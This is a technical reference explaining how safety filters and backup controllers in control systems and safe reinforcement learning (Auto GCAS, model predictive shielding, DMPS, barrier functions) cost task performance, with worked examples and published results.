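# What conservative backup controllers and frequent takeovers cost in task performance

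## How control is split between a task policy and a backup, and how the loss is counted

Split control runs one machine with two controllers. The first performs the task and may be a human pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network trained by trial and error. The second is much simpler, and its only purpose is to keep the machine safe. A monitor checks each action the first controller requests, and the second takes over when a check fails. Engineers have used this arrangement on aircraft, cars, walking robots, manipulator arms and spacecraft. Because the safety case depends on the simple controller and the switch, engineers do not have to verify the complicated controller to the same standard. However, the machine makes no progress on its task while it is braking, retreating or standing still. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is, what causes it and how much of it a better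 design would avoid.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how one such system saved a student pilot's life over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the F-16, Auto GCAS can perform only this manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. It continually projects the path the jet would follow if the manoeuvre started immediately, and it acts when that path meets the terrain map plus a buffer.

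The pilot here is the *task policy*, the controller that pursues the goal and carries no safety guarantee. The roll and pull-up is the *backup controller*, and the comparison with the terrain is the *monitor*. The monitor and backup controller together form a *safety filter*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise divides a filter into a monitor and a mechanism that intervenes. A *takeover* is a control step at which the filter replaces or alters the task policy's command, and the *takeover rate* is the share of steps that are takeovers, or the number of takeovers per episode. The *hand-back rule* is the condition for returning control to the task policy. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. For learned controllers, the usual measure of performance is the *return*, the total reward a policy collects over an episode.

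The designers of Auto GCAS tried to avoid needless takeovers from the start, ranking their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and then prevent collisions. To find out what counts as interference, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground and start a recovery when they could no longer bear to wait. From the results, the designers decided that a takeover less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment does not count as a nuisance.

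### The largest safe set and the certified set

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show that safety concerns the future as well as the present. The *largest safe set*, also called the viability kernel or the maximal controlled-invariant set, contains every state from which some controller could avoid failure forever.

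Let *d* be the car's distance to the wall in metres and *v* its speed towards the wall in metres per second, and let the car accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Stopping takes at least *v*²/2 metres, so the set contains exactly the states where *v*² ≤ 2*d*, in which the car is safe. The car may travel at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall.

Few machines have a safe set that can be computed exactly. Methods that compute safe sets in advance scale badly with the number of variables, and for complex machines they may produce a set far smaller than the true one. A working filter therefore relies on a *certified set*, the states from which it can verify that the machine can be kept safe. Suppose the car's backup controller brakes at only half strength. Its stopping distance is then *v*², so the certified set includes only states with *v*² ≤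 *d*, and the permitted speed at two metres drops from 2 to about 1.4 metres per second. The filter will reject a speed of 1.7 metres per second at that distance, even though it is safe. Rejecting safe states or actions is called *conservatism*, and a filter that rejects few of them is *permissive*.

Designers can compute the boundary of the certified set ahead of time, or simulate the backup from the current state while the machine runs. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but noise and model errors affect it more as the simulated recovery gets longer.

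### Switching filters and correcting filters

Filters also differ in what they do once a check fails. A switching filter discards the task policy's command and applies the backup's. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, and Auto GCAS is an example. A correcting filter searches for the permissible command closest to the task policy's. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering, while many researchers refer to control barrier functions.

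The correction works through a function *h* that is positive inside the certified set and zero on its boundary. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_task‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *u* is the command sent to the machine, *u*_task is the command the task policy wanted, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint lets *h* fall quickly while it is large and forbids any fall once it reaches zero. For the car with full brakes, *h* = 2*d* − *v*². Taking α(*h*) = *kh* and working out the derivative gives a ceiling on acceleration:

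*u* ≤ *k*(2*d* − *v*²)/(2*v*) − 1

Far from the wall, the ceiling is above what the engine can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. As the car nears the boundary, the ceiling falls smoothly towards −1, which is full braking.

Hobbs and colleagues ran both kinds of filter on this problem, starting the car at rest 1.75 units from the wall with a task policy that always commanded full acceleration. The switching filter allowed full acceleration and then jumped to full braking, while the correcting filter reduced acceleration gradually. Both kept the car in much the same region, though the correcting filter was slightly more conservative because α starts limiting acceleration before the car reaches the boundary. Switching can produce chatter, a rapid alternation between the two controllers that wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Correcting avoids chatter but needs derivatives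 and usually more computing power.

### The model predictive shielding check

Much of the research on learned task policies builds on a switching filter called *model predictive shielding* (MPS). *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced it for machines with known, deterministic dynamics. At each control step, MPS does the following.

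1. It takes the action the task policy proposes and computes the state one step ahead.
2. From that predicted state it simulates the backup controller for up to *N* steps.
3. The check succeeds if the simulated run reaches a state in which the backup can hold the machine safely for ever, such as a car at rest or a robot standing upright. It fails if the run enters an unsafe state first, or if the *N* steps run out.
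4. After a success the machine executes the proposed action. After a failure it executes the backup's action. The cycle then starts again.

A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the machine from it to permanent safety within the horizon. The safety proof shows by induction that a machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. If the check succeeds, the next state is recoverable because the filter has just simulated the recovery. If the check fails, the machine follows the backup one step along a path already known to be safe, so the next state is also recoverable. The proof does not depend on the quality of the task policy, which may be an untrained network.

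The backup's design strongly affects which states count as recoverable. Bastani builds the backup from a recovery policy, which tries to bring the machine to rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. A running robot would slow down under the recovery policy and stand still under the equilibrium policy. It may not stop completely, because the task policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the check. The check determines only whether this backup can rescue the machine within *N* steps. States that would need a better backup or more steps therefore count as lost.

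### Four gaps between the best return and the actual one

Splitting the loss into parts helps show where performance goes. This reference does so by comparing five levels of expected return from the same starting states, all inside the certified set. This accounting is the reference's own, not a standard result from the literature. The last column applies it to the car, which starts at rest two metres from the wall and has to reach it as soon as possible. The return is the negative of the time taken.

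| Level | Whose return it is | Car's time |
|---|---|---|
| J0 | The best policy with no safety requirement | 2.00 s |
| J1 | The best policy that never fails | 2.83 s |
| J2 | The best policy that stays in the certified set | 3.46 s |
| J3 | The best any task policy can get through the given filter | 3.74 s |
| J4 | The trained task policy, acting through the filter | 4.20 s |

With no safety requirement the car accelerates all the way and crashes after two seconds. The best safe driver accelerates for half the distance, brakes for the other half and comes to rest against the wall. If the backup has only half-strength brakes, a driver confined to the certified set must start slowing down a third of the way along. The fourth time assumes that the filter holds something in reserve for sensor delay and steps in once *v*² exceeds 0.8*d*. The last time is simply a supposition about an imperfectly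 trained driver. The loss is then

J0 − J4 = (J0 − J1) + (J1 − J2) + (J2 − J3) + (J3 − J4)

and the four gaps are the price of safety, the cost of a small certified set, the cost of the backup and switching rule, and the cost in learning. For the car they come to about 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. No gap can be negative, because each level allows only behaviour that the level above it also allows.

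Researchers who disagree about split control mostly disagree about which gap is largest. Those who see the loss as a necessary result of providing a guarantee emphasize J0 − J1 and J1 − J2. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, the filter has to learn how the machine moves, and it accepts a state only if a precomputed backup can recover it with high probability. The filter accepts fewer states when the learned model is less certain.

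A rival view blames backups that ignore the task and so stresses J2 − J3, but under MPS the loss from such a backup can fall in J3 − J4 instead. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose backup halts in front of an obstacle when it could have steered round it. MPS allows every action that leads to a recoverable state, so a task policy good enough never to trigger a takeover would lose no return to the backup's clumsiness, and J3 would equal J2. The halt then reduces return through J3 − J4, because an imperfect policy still triggers takeovers. A weak backup also lowers J2, because fewer states are recoverable. A gap between J2 and J3 appears when the filter keeps a reserve, as in the car example, or when a gust of wind triggers a takeover and the hand-back rule then keeps even an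 excellent task policy from regaining control for some time.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers the most optimistic view. It considers a perfect filter, which changes an action if and only if it would take the system out of the largest safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best return through such a filter equals the best return of any policy that never fails. In the notation above, J3 equals J1 and both middle gaps are zero. They also prove that a learning algorithm with the usual convergence guarantee keeps that guarantee when it trains through the filter, so J3 − J4 should close with enough training. J0 − J1 is unchanged.

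Experiments seldom observe J0. They usually measure the performance of a policy trained without a filter, which may fall well short of the best possible. This is why Oh and colleagues could find filtered policies that matched or beat unfiltered ones, even though J4 can never exceed J0.

Even a clean comparison may not show how much of a loss comes from the filter and how much from the safety requirement. Bastani tested the MPS filter on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with the distance travelled as the reward. The cart went farther without the filter. Over runs of 200 steps, the unfiltered policy also kept the pole within the safety limit every time, which suggests that the filter caused the whole loss. Over runs of 1,000 steps, however, the same policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states. Some of its extra distance may have come from tilting the pole in ways it could not sustain,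 and a policy that had to keep the pole upright indefinitely might have travelled less far. A second comparison is easier to interpret because both filtered versions used the same task policy. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the certified set shrank to states close to upright and at rest. The cart could hardly move and travelled the least of all, and this additional loss came from the smaller certified set.

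### Why the takeover rate is not the loss

The loss in task performance depends on both how often the backup takes over and how much each takeover reduces the return. Hobbs and colleagues recommend counting the steps on which a filter is active to compare how conservative two filters are, but only when both face the same task policy, because a reckless policy will often trigger even the most permissive filter. Banerjee and colleagues measure the effect of each takeover as recovery regret, the expected return given up by taking the backup's action instead of the best one.

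*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, September 2026) shows that how often a filter intervenes can be a poor guide to how much task performance is lost. The study simulated an F-16 whose pilot tracks a changing pitch angle while an automatic assistant adds its own command to the pilot's. The pilot was also simulated, using a linear equation with a gain, a lead time and a lag. The filter corrects the assistant's command and leaves the pilot's alone, which is the reverse of Auto GCAS, and its fallback is to switch the assistance off. It keeps the pilot's workload within limits rather than preventing a crash. Uzun and Yildiz tested it with healthy assistance and with four severe faults, and counted it as active whenever it changed the assistant's command. The table gives the change in tracking error relative to the pilot flying alone, so negative numbers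 are improvements.

| Assistance | Error without filter | Error with filter | Time filter active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Steadily drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Sign reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

In the fault cases, the filter was active between 67 and 100 percent of the time, yet the tracking error stayed within 14 percent of the pilot-only baseline. The filter was overriding harmful commands, so the overrides did not worsen performance and mostly improved it. It was active least when the assistance was healthy, but there it removed more than half of the assistance's benefit. Each case is a single simulated scenario with linear models of the aircraft and pilot, so the results can't be used to estimate how much performance a filter would lose in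 a real cockpit. They do show that a higher takeover rate does not necessarily mean a larger loss.

The effect of a takeover can also depend on the task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a filter leaves the command unchanged, and then tested them on two simulated tasks, with five trials each. In a narrow hallway swept by a fast obstacle, MPS left the task policy in charge 55.3 percent of the time, and the robot never reached its goal. Each takeover sent it back to a side pocket, undoing its progress. On a simulated highway, a correcting filter left the task policy's command unchanged 60.8 percent of the time, only slightly more, and the car completed every trial. A takeover there caused an unnecessary lane change.

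The backup's behaviour can matter just as much when the task and the trigger stay fixed. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) added a filter to a trained robot-arm policy in simulation to stop it from bridging the two terminals of a charged battery with a metal object. They kept the monitor and its safety margin the same and changed only what the arm did after the filter blocked a move. Holding still instead of backing away lowered the share of episodes in which the arm completed the task by between 0.281 and 0.302, and did not improve the hazard rate. A likely reason is that the policy keeps proposing the blocked move while the arm is stopped beside the terminals.

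Some of the cost appears only after the takeover has ended. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose task policy has a memory, which an override can degrade. The researchers sorted episodes into four groups by how much the memory had degraded. The rate of missions lost after hand-back rose from 39 percent in the least affected group to 54 percent in the most affected. The association held after they controlled for how far the override had moved the drone, its heading error and the distance to the nearest intruder. When they transplanted the memory formed during an override but kept the drone's physical state at hand-back the same, the collision rate rose by 4.6 percent. All of these collisions happened after the task policy had regained control, so a takeover count does not include the steps where they occurred.

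## The view that lost performance is the price of a safety guarantee

The performance lost to safety, J0 − J1, cannot be negative, but this doesn't determine its size. People who think a safety guarantee requires giving up performance argue that the loss is usually large, because the guarantee has to cover every disturbance the designer allows for, including those that hardly ever happen.

### The worst-case argument

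Suppose the car from the previous section drives in gusty weather, and a tailwind can push it towards the wall with an acceleration of up to *w* metres per second squared. The brakes deliver 1, so in the worst case the car slows at only 1 − *w*. The condition for safety tightens from *v*² ≤ 2*d* to

*v*² ≤ 2(1 − *w*)*d*

Two metres from the wall, the car may travel at up to 2 metres per second in still air. The limit falls to about 1.8 if the designer allows for gusts of 0.2, and to about 1.4 for gusts of 0.5. If the designer allows for gusts stronger than the brakes, the safe set is empty because no distance from the wall is enough. On most days the wind never reaches the strength the designer allowed for, and a car doing 1.9 metres per second would have stopped in time. The filter still takes over because its measurements cannot rule out such a gust.

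Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) present the general form of this argument in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They treat safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who, at every moment, picks the most harmful disturbance in the range the designer allows. The safe set contains the states from which the controller wins. They prove that a set that is safe against one range of disturbances is also safe against any narrower range, so widening the range can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

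Assuming a narrow range of disturbances does not avoid the loss of performance, because the safety guarantee no longer holds when a larger one occurs. Fisac and colleagues showed this with a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. They switched on a fan, which their model of the aircraft did not include, and the ordinary safety policy could no longer be relied on to prevent a crash. They then made the filter compare the measured motion with the model's predictions and take over when the two disagreed. This made the quadrotor back away from the fan, but it did so by making the filter more cautious, taking over in states that the original model counted as safe.

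Which of the four gaps this loss belongs to depends on the actual wind. If gusts of 0.5 really occur, the car has to give up the speed to be safe, and the loss belongs to J0 − J1. If gusts never exceed 0.2, the designer's assumption has made the certified set smaller than necessary, and the excess loss belongs to J1 − J2. Better wind measurements could recover only the excess loss.

Designers seldom know the true range of disturbances. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) says that known bounds are uncommon in practice and that assuming them leads to "overly conservative performance". Some kinds of noise have no upper bound, and *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that worst-case filters do not apply to them. Both papers allow a small probability of failure instead. *Distributionally Robust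 Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) takes a middle course by requiring its bound on the probability of failure to hold for every probability distribution close enough to the available data. With these designs, designers can adjust how much performance they give up, because accepting more risk gives them a larger certified set.

### Never failing and rarely failing

Many learning algorithms called "safe" make a weaker promise than a filter does. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety requirement. Three of them matter most here, and they look like this when the only concern is to stay out of unsafe states:

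| Requirement | What the policy must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected failures | E[number of unsafe steps in an episode] ≤ ξ |
| Limit on the chance of failure | P[at least one unsafe step in an episode] ≤ ξ |
| Never failing | P[unsafe at step *t*] = 0 for every *t* |

Suppose a robot stays safe in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and spends 100 steps in unsafe states in the other one. Its chance of failure is 0.001 per episode, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.1. It would therefore meet a 1 percent limit on the chance of failure but break a limit of 0.01 on expected unsafe steps. If the requirement were that the robot never enter an unsafe state, only a policy with no bad episodes would meet it.

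The chance of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number therefore limits the chance to the same value, but it also rejects some policies whose chance of an unsafe step is acceptable. Wachi and colleagues conclude that requirements that must hold with certainty usually increase safety and reduce reward. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another survey, covers only hard limits that apply at every step.

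Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on expected cost generally do not keep to their limit while the policy is still learning. Their method can limit the chance of failure instead, and with high probability it keeps any violation during training below a known bound. A designer who wants no violation can tighten the limit by that amount, which again trades a margin for certainty. Part of the margin comes from sampling error, and halving that error takes about four times as many trial episodes. The rest comes from bias in the estimates, which more episodes do not remove.

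### How certainty widens the margin

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, a study by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, quantifies this trade-off. Their filter learns how the machine moves using Gaussian processes, statistical models that return a best estimate and a standard deviation for any input. The standard deviation is small near past data and grows with distance from it. Each state variable has its own model, which predicts how much that variable will change over the next step.

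The backup is a linear controller that pushes the machine towards a resting point, harder the further away it is. Around that point lies an invariant set, a region the machine never leaves while the backup is in charge. The filter's check resembles the MPS check, but it follows a cloud of possible states instead of a single one. It starts from the sensor reading and predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the state after one task action, then after each backup action for up to *N* further steps. After every prediction it replaces the cloud with a bell curve of the same mean and covariance, which keeps the next prediction simple enough to calculate directly. It then draws an ellipsoid around the mean:

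(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) ≤ *z*²

Each ellipsoid extends *z* standard deviations from the mean. The task action passes if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The designer sets *z* through a tolerance ε, the failure probability accepted at each step, using Φ(*z*) = 1 − ε, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tolerances add up over an episode. At 0.01 percent per step, the chance of a failure somewhere in 200 steps is at most 2 percent, so the filter is proven safe with probability at least 0.98. At 1 percent per step, the sum exceeds 100 percent and there is no longer any guarantee. Long episodes therefore require a very small tolerance.

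The cart-and-pole task shows how a small tolerance restricts the controller. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical. The table gives the largest predicted angle that would pass the check if the model's standard deviation were 1 degree or 3 degrees, values chosen for illustration.

| Tolerance per step | Margin in standard deviations | Largest angle, deviation of 1° | Largest angle, deviation of 3° |
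|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.7° | 5.0° |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 8.9° | 2.7° |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 8.3° | 0.8° |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 7.7° | none |

Tightening the tolerance a thousandfold widens the margin by only 83 percent. That reduces the permitted angle by two degrees if the model is accurate, but a poor model leaves no permitted angle at all, and the backup controller never gives up control. Fisac and colleagues reached the same conclusion for their own filter, warning that a confidence level close to 1 may leave a "small or even empty safe set". The performance lost to a stricter guarantee thus depends heavily on how accurately the designer or the learning algorithm has modeled the machine.

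Calculating the margin directly avoids simulating random recoveries, which would take about 46,000 simulations per decision at a tolerance of 0.01 percent and ten times as many at 0.001 percent. However, the calculation is valid only if the true distribution of states is close to a bell curve. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this and found good agreement for the cart, but on the obstacle-avoidance tasks the distributions failed the test for symmetry at every step from the 12th to the 20th. The guarantee also holds only once the models have enough data, and some violations occurred early in training.

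### What the filtered policies earned

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their filter with four other methods on ten simulated tasks. Two of these, MPS and DMPS, are also filters, and DMPS is a later version of MPS with a backup that takes the task into account. The other two, CPO and PPO-Lag, have no filter or backup and train the policy to keep its expected failures under a limit. The table shows average returns on five of the tasks, with the share of safe episodes in brackets for the unfiltered methods. All three filters were safe in every episode at the end of training.

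| Task | New filter | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole2 | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (0.98) | 171 (0.81) |
| mountain_car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) |
| obstacle2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
| road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.97) | 22.9 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

The cartpole2 row is the best evidence for this view. CPO scored 2 percentage points lower on safety but earned more than twice as much reward as the best filter. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a "clear trade-off" in some environments and name this task as an example.

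The Hopper row seems to show the opposite, since CPO earned only five points more than the filters. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that gets one point for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still throughout would earn exactly 1,000. The new filter took over at every step.

Ordinary trained hoppers earn far more reward than either method did here. In *ProDVI* (2026), enlarged versions of two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, reached 3,009 and 2,926, while random actions earned 25. Four of the methods in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored between 2,699 and 2,856, but two others scored only 1,612 and 313. Plain SAC averaged 2,520 in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026), and an older algorithm, PPO, averaged 1,621. The filtered robot therefore earned about a third to two-fifths of what a well-trained hopper usually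 gets, and none of the reward for hopping. CPO, at 1,005, had barely learned to hop either, so comparing the filtered robot with it is a poor way to measure how much the filter reduced performance.

The safety requirement does not explain why the robot stood still. By default, Gymnasium's *Hopper* environment ends an episode when the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians. Goodall and Belardinelli used the same limits as their safety requirement, so any hopper still moving at step 1,000 has met it throughout. A hopper can move fast and stay within these limits, although the published averages do not show how many of the ordinary hoppers reached step 1,000.

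### Whether the guarantee caused the loss

According to the worst-case argument, filters lose return because they guard against disturbances. Goodall and Belardinelli tested MPS and DMPS without disturbances or sensor noise, because both filters need exact knowledge of a deterministic machine. The two still scored only 43.2 and 65.1 on cartpole2. The new filter, which faced noise and an unknown machine, scored 30.7, but it may have scored lower than MPS by chance, since both scores had standard errors above 10. The Hopper task had sensor noise but no disturbances for any method.

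A comparison between two of the cart tasks suggests that the loss comes from a mismatch between the backup's behaviour and the task, not from the guarantee itself. The plain version has the same cart, safety limits and backup as cartpole2, but it rewards the cart simply for keeping the pole up, and all three filters earned the maximum of 200. On cartpole2, the same guarantee came with a large loss of performance. According to the study's main text, the cartpole2 reward is for reaching a velocity of 0.1; according to the appendix, it is for a position of at least 0.1. Under either rule the backup earns nothing, because it brings the cart to rest at the centre of the track.

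A supporter of the view could answer that cartpole2 rewards risk, so staying safe there means giving up more reward, but CPO's results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. An episode can earn at most 200 points, so the 2 percent of episodes that failed contributed at most 4 points to CPO's average of 152. The safe episodes must therefore have averaged at least 151. Returns of that size are clearly possible without a failure, although a policy certain never to fail might have to settle for somewhat less.

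PPO-Lag's score of 171 is weaker evidence still, because the policy did not meet even its own requirement, a limit of 0.01 on expected discounted cost. If a failure costs one unit, then with a discount factor of 0.99 a failure on the last of 200 steps still counts for 0.13. Failing in 19 percent of episodes therefore produced an expected cost of at least 0.025. Because PPO-Lag earned its score while breaking its limit, the score doesn't show what a designer could gain by choosing a softer limit.

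In obstacle2, we can calculate from the rules how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. A point has to travel from one corner of a square area to the other, with an obstacle in the way. It gets 30 points for arriving, plus a progress reward that adds up to the straight-line distance between start and goal, about 4.2. PPO-Lag earned this maximum of 34.2 by going through the obstacle in every episode. Going around it would have earned just as much, since the progress reward depends only on where the point starts and finishes, and the detour takes roughly 130 of the 200 steps allowed. J0 − J1 is therefore practically zero, so the new filter must have lost its 11 points in the other three gaps.

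The methods also learn differently, which makes their performance harder to compare. The new filter trains its policy inside the learned model of the machine, whereas CPO and PPO-Lag learn only from direct experience. This is a likely reason the filtered policy beat both on mountain_car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill and CPO ended with a negative return. These wins are evidence of better training, not evidence that the safety guarantee improves performance.

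Goodall and Belardinelli blame the lost performance on Hopper on the backup and its invariant set, which they call "extremely small relative to the Hopper's operational range". Their backup can only hold the robot near a standing position. They enlarged the set in rounds until simulated runs began to leave it, which happened after three successful rounds. A hopping robot spends almost all its time outside such a set and, by the filter's estimate, too far away to return. Even for this small set, safety is not completely certain, because each round used 256 simulated runs, and 256 successes can only rule out failure rates above about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

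None of this refutes the worst-case argument, since a wider range of disturbances shrinks the safe set and a stricter tolerance widens the margin. But the returns in the study also depend on the limits of its one backup and on differences between the learning algorithms. To measure how much performance is lost to the guarantee, an experimenter would have to hold the backup, the model and the learning algorithm fixed and vary only the tolerance, but Goodall and Belardinelli report results at a single tolerance for each task.

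## The view that the loss comes from backups that ignore the task

On the cartpole2 task in the previous section, all three filters lost most of the reward because their backup brought the cart to rest where it earned nothing. Some researchers think filters usually lose reward this way. In their view, guaranteeing safety need not reduce reward much, because a machine in danger can usually do something that is both safe and useful for the task. They think the loss occurs because the backups never search for such an action.

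Most backups ignore the task by design. A simulated recovery passes the MPS check only if it ends in a state the machine can hold indefinitely, and standing still is often the easiest such state to reach and verify. Bastani set two goals for the filter, to keep the machine safe and to use the task policy as often as possible. Neither concerns how well the machine performs the task while the backup is in control. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) had the backup steer toward the resting state closest to the machine's current state, regardless of the goal's location. Designers still choose such backups. The backup in *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planner that uses a learned model of the world, stops the machine, so the planner can calculate a recovery's safety margins directly instead of making and calibrating further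 predictions.

A backup that only brakes can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. Suppose a pillar stands between a robot and its goal, and the task policy always heads straight for the goal. When the robot gets close to the pillar, the check fails and the backup brakes. At the next step the task policy proposes the same direction, the check fails again, and the backup keeps the robot where it is. This continues until the episode ends, unless the pillar moves or the task policy proposes something else.

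### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues put a number on this kind of loss in 2024. They defined recovery regret as

RR = E over *s* ~ ρ of [ 𝟙(*s*) · ( V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, π_backup(*s*)) ) ]

The formula has four ingredients:

- 𝟙(*s*) is 1 if the task policy's action in state *s* fails the check and 0 otherwise, so only takeovers count.
- V\*(*s*) is the highest expected return available from *s*.
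- Q\*(*s*, π_backup(*s*)) is the expected return from taking the backup's action once and acting optimally ever after. Subtracting it from V\*(*s*) gives the cost of that one action.
- ρ describes how often the filtered machine visits each state, with earlier visits counting for more: ρ(*s*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(*s*ₜ = *s*). The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards worth less.

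Suppose the robot at the pillar could steer round it and reach the goal in 20 steps, for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, V\* is 10 × 0.99²⁰, or 8.18. If the backup makes the robot stand still for one step, the reward comes one step later, so Q\* for that action is 0.99 × 8.18, or 8.10, a loss of only 0.08. If the robot stands still forever, it loses 0.08 at every step, and the discounted sum of those losses is 0.0818 / (1 − 0.99), or 8.18, which is the entire return.

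Recovery regret is only part of the total loss. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, the discounted return a policy loses relative to the best one is

(RR + the same average over states where the task policy is in control) / (1 − γ)

A task policy can therefore have no recovery regret and still perform badly, for example if it learns to avoid takeovers by staying away from the goal. Banerjee and colleagues also do not limit V\* to safe behaviour, so if the quickest route is dangerous, recovery regret includes some of the performance lost by staying safe.

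### How DMPS plans a recovery

Banerjee and colleagues presented dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) at NeurIPS in 2024. DMPS kept the MPS check but changed what happened when the check failed. Each control step went as follows.

1. The filter simulated the task policy's action followed by the plain backup. If the run ended safely, the machine executed the action.
2. If the check failed, a planner looked for the sequence of actions with the highest value of Σ γⁱ R(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + γⁿ Q(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ), where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *n* − 1. It considered only sequences that stayed in states from which the plain backup could recover.
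3. The machine executed the first action of the best plan, and the cycle started again.
4. If the planner found no plan, the plain backup acted.

The sum in step 2 is the reward the plan would earn over the next *n* steps. The last term is the task policy's learned estimate of the reward after that. Banerjee and colleagues illustrated its purpose with a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Both routes look equally good within the planning horizon, but a puddle beyond the horizon on the right-hand route would reduce the reward. The learned estimate accounts for the puddle, so the robot goes left.

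The planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising plans but also explores some it has rarely tried. From each state it expanded, it sampled ten actions and discarded those that led to unrecoverable states. With a horizon of five steps and 100 expansions, it examined about 1,000 states per plan, compared with about 111,000 if it had tried ten actions from every state.

DMPS also used the planner during training. Whenever the check failed, DMPS added to the training data both the blocked action, with a large penalty, and the action the machine took instead, with the reward it earned. The task policy could therefore eventually learn to propose the detour on its own.

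### What the theorem promises

Banerjee and colleagues proved that, with unlimited search, the recovery regret of DMPS is at most of order γⁿ, so it shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. The proof rests on how much an error in the learned estimate can matter. Let *B* be the largest such error among the states the machine can reach in *n* steps. The planner multiplies the estimate by γⁿ, so it misjudges the value of any plan by at most *B*γⁿ. At worst it overrates its own plan by that amount and underrates the best plan by the same amount. For the planned action *a* this gives

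0 ≤ V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 2*B*γⁿ + ε_m

Here ε_m is the loss from stopping the search after *m* samples. It goes to zero as *m* grows if the planner eventually finds a plan whenever one exists and its plans approach the best one. The machine must also be deterministic and its model perfect.

The remaining assumptions keep *B* under control, and the theorem has three versions:

| Assumptions | Order of the bound |
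|---|---|
| The learned estimate is within ε of the true value everywhere | εγⁿ |
| Rewards are bounded, states and actions form a closed and bounded set, and the learned estimate is continuous | γⁿ |
| The learned and true values change at a limited rate, each step moves the machine a limited distance, and the starting states and actions are bounded | *n*γⁿ |

The bound's exponential decline is slow at realistic horizons. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, γ⁵ is 0.95, so looking five steps ahead tightens the bound by only 5 percent compared with no lookahead. Halving the bound takes 69 steps, and the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the horizon. In practice the bound depends mostly on *B*, the accuracy of the learned estimate.

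The horizon had a much larger effect in the experiments than the theorem suggests. On one of the hardest tasks, a planner that looked one step ahead earned far less reward and triggered many more takeovers than one that looked five steps ahead, although γⁿ is almost the same for both. A nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one but ended at the same level.

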